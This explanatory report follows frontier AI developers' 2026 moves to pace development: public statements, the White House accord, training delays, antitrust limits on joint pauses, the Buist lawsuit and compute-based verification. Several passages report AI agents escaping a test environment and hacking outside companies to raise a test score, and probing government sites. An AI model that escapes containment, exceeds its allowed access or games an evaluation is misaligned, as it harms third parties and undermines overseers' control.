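In the butcher and baker experiment, players cooperated far more often after a loudspeaker announcement than after private messages. In early 2026, the leaders of several frontier developers spoke publicly about a hypothetical pause, and by September they were publicly agreeing that the industry should slow down. But their statements were much vaguer than the hot dog price announced in the experiment, and it is harder to tell whether the speakers meant them.

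### From Davos to the July petition

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every competitor did. He risked little, since no rival could meet that condition alone. Amodei, who was also at Davos, published a 38-page essay a week later warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage without quick and skilful intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He had earlier dismissed stopping the technology as impossible, because foreign rivals would carry on and too much money was at stake.

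On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules. Anthropic accepted that all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, but gave few details. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

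On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused training, and Altman began to talk about pacing AI development. By the end of the month more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had endorsed the petition as a company and that Amodei and several of his co-founders had signed it.

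The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) quotes them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, and said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. People could sign the petition without agreeing on when to use the tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and called for developers to coordinate to slow the race. The petition did at least show employees at each company that hundreds of their counterparts elsewhere shared their worry, and everyone could see the same list of names.

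### Nine hours in September

Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. Berkowitz (2026) records the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Within about an hour, Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, quoted the essay on X and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman posted that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work.

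In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two spent on getting AI systems to behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

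By "pacing" Amodei did not mean halting training. He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
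- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised inspection unconditionally, but its limits on speed depended on other companies and governments. The three executives who replied promised nothing specific in their posts. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

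Nine days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals. OpenAI planned to use it to work on safety as well, and to keep people involved. A developer can consistently plan to build such a system and want everyone to build it more slowly, but Altman's post gave no indication of how much more slowly he had in mind.

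### The White House accord

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). It said it would resume only when it was confident that more safeguards were in place, and that it expected to pause again. President Trump, who thought the fears were overblown, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

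Three days after that report, Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to Martinez (2026), in *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*.

In the one-page accord, the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", which include internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, only a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it "a start". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

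All five developers had now publicly committed to outside evaluation, which only Anthropic had promised on September 12. None had agreed to slow down. That same day OpenAI announced new products, including a personal assistant, meant to make AI more independent and persistent.

### The announcements of November 30

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Pretraining would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei said no incident had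 prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wanted a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

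On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

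The table separates what the parties promised from what they left to others.

| Announcement | Stated wish | Promised whatever rivals do | Depends on others | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 12 | Slower growth in capabilities | Access for outside evaluators | Limits on speed | Whether evaluators are at work |
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis, September 12 | A slower pace, or a move in that direction | Nothing specific | Everything else | Very little |
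| OpenAI, late September | More safeguards before training resumes | A pause of no fixed length | Nothing | Very little, since OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough |
| Six companies, September 29 | Self-policing | Controls and audits, without penalties | Any future law | Whether evaluators and board oversight are in place |
| Anthropic, November 30 | A law that includes a speed limit | A six-week training delay, a 14-day wait and a pause in releases | Longer waits for all developers | Releases directly, the rest only with inside access |
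| OpenAI, November 30 | Shared limits on capability | Never to build superintelligence at the price of human control | Where the limits lie and who enforces them | Whether OpenAI publishes its scores |

OpenAI's promise never to give up human control has no practical effect until someone decides which systems would break it. Anthropic's delay is far more modest, but it has dates, and people with access to the company's computers can tell whether it is happening.

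### What became common knowledge?

The replies of September 12 were close to an announcement made to everyone at once. Each executive posted where the others, their staff and their investors would see it, and each must have known that the others were reading. By that evening, it was probably common knowledge that the leaders of four rival companies (Zuckerberg was not one of them) had endorsed a slower pace.

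In the earlier example, four developers will each pause only if at least three of them do. If all four announced this publicly, they could pause together. The four leaders' announcements were much less definite. None named a speed, a starting date or the rivals that would have to join. They also may not have meant the same thing by "pacing". Amodei meant taking enough time to make models safe, whereas the AI Futures Project uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. OpenAI's proposal in November would cap how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could therefore meet its own definition without meeting a rival's.

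The posts also showed little about how dangerous each leader thought the technology was. Musk endorsed Amodei's argument in three words, but neither Altman nor Hassabis repeated the warning about the next 6 to 12 months. Rivals could not tell from the posts whether either man saw enough danger to prefer a joint slowdown to racing.

Intentions are the hardest to establish, because developers unwilling to slow down still benefit when their rivals do, so they also have a reason to endorse pacing. Suppose a rival initially has a 50 percent chance of being willing to slow down. If 90 percent of willing developers and 80 percent of unwilling ones would endorse pacing in public, an endorsement raises that chance to only 53 percent. In the stag hunt between A and B, a developer needs a two-thirds chance to justify slowing down.

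A step that sets a developer back can be stronger evidence than a statement that it is willing to slow down. Suppose 60 percent of willing developers would delay a major training run, but only 20 percent of unwilling ones. Seeing a delay would then raise the estimated chance that a developer is willing from 53 to 77 percent. These figures are invented, and even a willing rival may not pause if it doubts that the others will. But the example shows why Anthropic's delay could matter more to OpenAI than Anthropic's essays, provided OpenAI believes that the delay is real and that it sets Anthropic back.

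In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. A third thought Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for so small a gain unless superintelligence was only months away. On that view, the promise is least reliable near the end of the race, when rivals would most need to rely on it.

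### Training, releases and spending since September

The most visible change was in training schedules, though the public statements may not have caused it. OpenAI had already paused once in July, before the petition and the September essays, and both of its pauses followed security incidents. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a change, because no incident prompted it. But Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own safety standards and did not present it as a response to anything OpenAI had done. Neither case shows one developer slowing down because a rival had.

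Anthropic also disclosed its delay late. Pretraining would have started in November, but rivals learned of the change only on November 30. Up to four weeks of the six-week delay could already have passed before OpenAI had a chance to match it. OpenAI announced its September pause almost at once but gave no date for resuming, so its rivals could not plan around it either.

Amodei argues that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is so small because the delay holds up one training run while the rest of Anthropic's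 research carries on, including work that will speed up later models.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Releasing a model six weeks late can lose customers to a competitor even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous. But if the low estimate is right, the delay probably does little harm to Anthropic's long-term position in the race, so it is a weaker signal that the company is willing to slow down.

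The 14-day wait could achieve more because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, applied to every small improvement in a model, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

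Release dates are a poor guide to a developer's willingness to slow down. In the two months before the petition, the American government made Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks under export controls. It also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A rival that saw only the dates could have mistaken compliance with a government order for voluntary restraint. A developer that pauses releases can also keep using a finished model internally, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay that internal use.

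Spending shows no sign of a slowdown. In October the four largest compute buyers still planned to spend more in 2026 than they had planned in January. But they had committed most of that money before September, so their plans for 2027 will be a better test. The developers were raising money too. The day after the companies signed the accord, Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu also reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei announced the training delay. Shareholders will expect a return on new capital, although it does not oblige a developer to race.

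### Should the developers have acted alone?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied to the September 12 posts that night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by backing rules that large companies can afford to follow and small competitors cannot.

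Critics had raised the same charge against the July petition. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also lists the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, and says all these criticisms have some merit.

OpenAI answers that cautious developers would fall behind without shared rules. That is a fair reply in a stag hunt. In a rough example from one reader of the LessWrong post, Anthropic thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well in its own hands and only 60 percent in a rival's, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But Sacks was right to ask for action, because a developer that never intended to slow down would give the same answer as OpenAI.

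By early December, OpenAI had paused training, even though this set it back somewhat, and Anthropic had delayed a model and reassigned staff. These steps partly meet Sacks's challenge, but they are small compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Sacks had been satisfied with less when the companies signed the accord. He said then that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, although they had not agreed to slow down.

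In some respects, Amodei's legislative proposals don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. A company trying to write its own rules would probably want a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states mostly free to go further, and developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But licensed testing and resident evaluators could still cost a newcomer proportionally more than they cost Anthropic. That advantage would be smaller if the rules applied only to frontier developers.

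In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei about state law and liability but objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company with good safety practices pushes others to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too. The trade might be worthwhile if Anthropic's practices were good enough to copy, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". He adds that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

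Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that leaders have more influence. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when they tell the companies they turned down why, those companies become much more interested in it. Outside evaluation may have spread in a similar way between September 12 and the accord, though pressure from the White House is another possible cause. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei admits the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence.

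Lifland objects because he thinks it would take many years of slowdown, not one or two, to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

The underlying question in all these disagreements is who should set the pace. OpenAI has said since June that governments must decide, and the petition's signatories appealed to Washington. But on the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government had left the pace to the companies, which were waiting for it to set a common one.

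## May competitors agree to slow down or share safety information?

Developers that wanted the government to set a common pace had a legal reason not to set one themselves, because a court could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel under American antitrust law. In his essay of September 12, Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' public statements.

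Developers can probably share safety findings and test one another's models with little legal risk. A joint pause could reduce the danger far more, but it is the form of cooperation most likely to be illegal.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they won't consider any justification. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this group.

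Restricting output has much the same effect as fixing prices. Suppose competing mills sell 100 tonnes of flour at $500 a tonne. If they agree to sell only 90 tonnes and the price rises to $600, their revenue goes up from $50,000 to $54,000, while their customers get less flour and pay more for it. A pause in AI development could hurt customers differently, because subscribers would pay the same price for models that improved more slowly.

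Courts sometimes make exceptions when competitors must cooperate to offer a product at all. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams cannot hold a contest without agreeing on some rules, though it still ruled against the television restrictions. Developers would find it harder to make this argument, since they already sell competing models.

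Safety is not a reliable defence either. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who weren't their customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, so developers would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger.

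The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win normally receive three times their losses. A promise by federal officials not to sue therefore removes only part of the risk.

### Can companies agree by speaking in public?

Section 1 bans only agreements between companies, so a developer that slows down on its own does not violate it, even if every rival then does the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territory. The Supreme Court sided with the companies because the customers offered no facts suggesting an agreement rather than separate decisions that each made business sense.

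Companies can agree without meeting. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1939, the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to set minimum ticket prices for later showings of their films at other cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, which made the plan close to common knowledge, because every distributor knew that the others had received the same request. The distributors largely complied, and the Court found a conspiracy, although nobody had shown that they had spoken to one another.

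The FTC can also act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts, under a separate law that private plaintiffs cannot use. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. The company's chief executive had explained on an earnings call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. A developer may have better reasons than Valassis did, but it takes a similar risk if it publicly offers to slow down on the condition that its competitors do too.

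Companies face less antitrust risk when they ask the government for rules. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for laws that would reduce competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore campaign together for a mandatory pause that they could not safely agree to between themselves.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways for developers to stop. Fixing a common stopping date is much riskier under antitrust law, because it creates exactly the agreement that a plaintiff needs to prove. If one developer stops first and the others follow after seeing it stop, each can argue that it decided alone. Felstead notes that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause more effective would also prove that the companies had agreed.

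### From publishing findings to pausing together

The table applies Felstead's analysis to five kinds of cooperation, starting with the least risky.

| What developers do | Main antitrust concern | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes its own safety findings | Very little, since nobody has agreed to anything | Lawful |
| They share incident reports | Reports could reveal release dates or product plans | Rule of reason, with low risk if they share only safety facts |
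| They test one another's models | Testers could learn what a rival will soon sell | Rule of reason, with more risk for unreleased models |
| They adopt a common release standard | It could delay products or shut out small competitors | Rule of reason if an open standards body writes it, but riskier if it works as a joint release schedule |
| They agree to pause | They restrict output | Serious risk of being illegal per se |

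If an AI agent escapes from a test environment, its developer can tell rivals which flaw the agent used and how to fix it. Telling them that the incident will delay its next model until March is riskier under competition law, because rivals would learn that they can postpone their own releases without losing customers. That information could help them compete less, even if nobody suggests it. However, a rival deciding whether to slow down for safety would want to know about the delay more than anything else.

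A common standard can favour the companies that write it. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as protected lobbying. Large AI developers could similarly push for a release test that only they could afford to run. Setting standards through an open process and publishing the technical reasons for them would make this harder.

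Felstead examines a pause scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers then hear about the failure and stop comparable work until they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on what obliges them to stop:

- If each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk.
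- If they sign a contract with one another, a court could treat it as an output restriction and condemn it per se.
- If each signs separately with the same outside auditor, they have a better case for the rule of reason, especially if the tests are objective. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- If a law requires them to stop, they are not conspiring when they obey it.

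OpenAI's charter promises that if a project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Felstead thinks OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but would need the other developer's consent to help. The two could then be making an illegal agreement to restrict output.

### What developers already share

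Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which members exchange safety information. Felstead notes in a 2025 paper that very few details of how this works are public. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how often a member has warned the others, or whether a warning has ever changed a developer's plans. xAI is not listed as a member, so the agreement does not cover every American frontier developer.

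Direct cooperation has produced more visible results. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published what they found. Anthropic reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

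An earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), suggests that fear of regulators may have kept the two companies from testing each other's unreleased models. Commercial secrecy is at least as likely an explanation, since neither would want to show a rival its next product. Tests of public models also reveal little about how fast either company is working on the next ones.

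### Buist v. Anthropic

Paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in northern California on September 18, 2026. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this reduced the value of a subscription. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

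Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on press reports and public statements by named executives. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted in their replies. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they also cite the July petition as a sign that the coordination had begun months earlier.

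The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver, and the statements that followed, as evidence that the companies knowingly took a legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

They object to "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability". They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and they accept that a company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

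The September posts seem a weak basis for the case because they were too vague to show what the companies had agreed to do. Altman's remark about not waiting is less damaging when read in full. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him welcoming consistent federal safety requirements just before the remark, which was about beginning "the work of providing this confidence". That could mean safety checks rather than slower development. The plaintiffs would also have to show that their subscriptions got worse because of an agreement, rather than technical problems or separate decisions.

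Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because it points to private discussions. The companies may have talked only about testing and security. But if the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about those talks.

The four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment on September 19. No ruling had been reported by early December.

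The suit may already affect what developers are willing to say. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, Amodei presented the delay as the company's own decision, which is also the legally safest explanation. A developer that slowed down because a rival had done so would have good reason not to say so, and other developers might then never learn that one company's restraint had led another to slow down.

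### Ways to make cooperation safer

Officials could start by publishing guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements they would normally not challenge. One zone covered competitors whose combined market share was no more than 20 percent. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. A joint project between two of the five American frontier developers might have qualified for the research zone, but a project involving all five would not have.

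The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, reported in *The Prompt* (2026) that the agencies were working on new ones by July. Felstead wants the new guidelines to include a safe harbour for joint safety research, meaning a description of conduct that the agencies will treat as lawful, and to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

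A group of developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Even a favourable answer covers only the department's present intentions, and an unclear one could leave the developers worse off than before they asked.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection. Courts must judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. If a court found that subscribers had lost $100 million, the companies would then owe that amount instead of $300 million. Joint safety tests would probably qualify if the developers signed a contract, but a pause probably would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply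 of products. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time, follow a transparent process and remain open to review.

Congress could go further and exempt some conduct from antitrust law. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance that help prevent "a frontier model risk". Felstead supports such an exemption for information sharing. For a pause, he thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

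### Should developers get a waiver?

A waiver could help even if safety cooperation is already legal. Felstead thinks most such cooperation would probably survive in court, but a company's lawyers may still advise against it if winning would take years and losing would mean triple damages. An exemption for pauses would also help developers enforce them, because courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law. If a pause agreement were lawful, developers could include penalties for breaking it that are large enough to make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.

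Amodei asked for protection only for certain conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. As the headline suggests, the administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators were more receptive and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill.

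In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, an article in the political magazine Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" and favour structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

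For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown for safety needs special protection. One position it put to them was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles are enough to identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The experts also considered whether regulators should give clearer guidance.

Guidance may well be enough for incident reports and joint tests, which are probably lawful already. It would protect a pause much less, because private plaintiffs could still sue. A waiver that bound only federal agencies would have the same weakness and would not have prevented the *Buist* case. But a broad exemption would let a few companies decide when everyone gets better AI, and they might not use that power for safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, two cooperating developers can earn more by taking turns at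 dangerous development than by keeping to a safe pace. So if Congress allows pauses, it has good reason to require a specific danger, a time limit and outside supervision.

### Europe and Britain

European Union law bans agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. Unlike the American per se rule, it allows companies to defend any kind of restriction. They must show that the restriction improves products or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that nothing less restrictive would work and that enough competition remains. Agreements to limit output rarely meet these conditions.

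A European case about car makers resembles a joint AI slowdown more closely than most price-fixing cases do. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission told the companies that some technical cooperation was allowed, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. An AI slowdown would differ in that developers would be holding back a technology that might cause harm rather than one that reduces it. But the case shows that companies can break European law by agreeing to limit technical progress, even if they don't discuss prices.

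British law has a similar ban and similar grounds for exemption. In 2023 Britain's competition authority published guidance on environmental agreements that could serve as a model for AI safety. For agreements that fight climate change, the authority counts the benefits to all British consumers, not only those who buy the companies' products. It also invites companies to discuss their plans with it informally, and does not expect to fine them if it raised no concerns. A safety agreement would be much easier to defend if the authority counted the benefits of avoiding an AI disaster in the same way.

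Neither European nor British competition law offers triple damages, so private suits are less of a threat than in the United States. But both can apply to agreements between American companies that affect European or British customers, and an American exemption would not protect developers there.

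## Can limits on compute and inspections show that rivals have slowed?

Even where competition law lets developers agree to slow down, each will want to know whether the others are keeping to the agreement. Most proposals for checking start with compute, because chips are much easier to track than ideas. A few companies design the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and a large training run can draw as much electricity as a small city.

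### From a chip count to a training limit

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

C = N × s × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, u is the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), and t is the running time in seconds. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. At 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform

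100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose developers agree to use no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on any one model. These chips would reach the limit in 29 days. An inspector who could count the chips but not see what they were running would have to allow for perfect utilisation, at which the chips would reach the limit in 12 days. After that, the developer would have to show that the chips had been running other work. The agreement would also have to define an operation, since many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

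The table shows how long different numbers of these chips would take to reach two possible limits at 40 percent utilisation. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

| Chips | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 96 days | 2.6 years | 4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
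| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 1.7 million | 4 hours | 41 hours | 2,400 megawatts |

The last row is roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Every frontier developer has enough chips to break either limit quickly, so inspectors would mainly need to find out how developers were using them.

### Checks from outside

The table compares five proposed checks.

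| Check | What it can detect | How quickly | Secrets it exposes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Runs that the developer declares | Within weeks | Training compute, to a regulator | Required in the European Union above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Chip registry and location checks | Missing or relocated chips | Seconds for a location check, longer for an inventory | Size and sites of the fleet | Optional location software, no general registry |
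| Cloud-customer records | Large rentals | Within days | A customer's spending and scale | Cloud companies keep them for billing |
| Power meters and satellite images | Size of a site and how busy it is | Hours for meters, weeks or months for images | Patterns of use | Both exist, but rivals can see only the images |
| Embedded evaluators | The kind of work and its pace | At once, if they may report it | Almost everything, to the evaluators | Working at Anthropic, with a pilot at OpenAI |

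The easiest check is to have developers report their own training runs. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training. An American executive order of 2023 required reports of runs above 10<sup>26</sup>, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed later that year, uses the same figure to decide which developers must publish their safety plans. These thresholds impose duties on developers but don't limit training. A developer could also hide a run by leaving it out of its reports, and catching this would require independent evidence.

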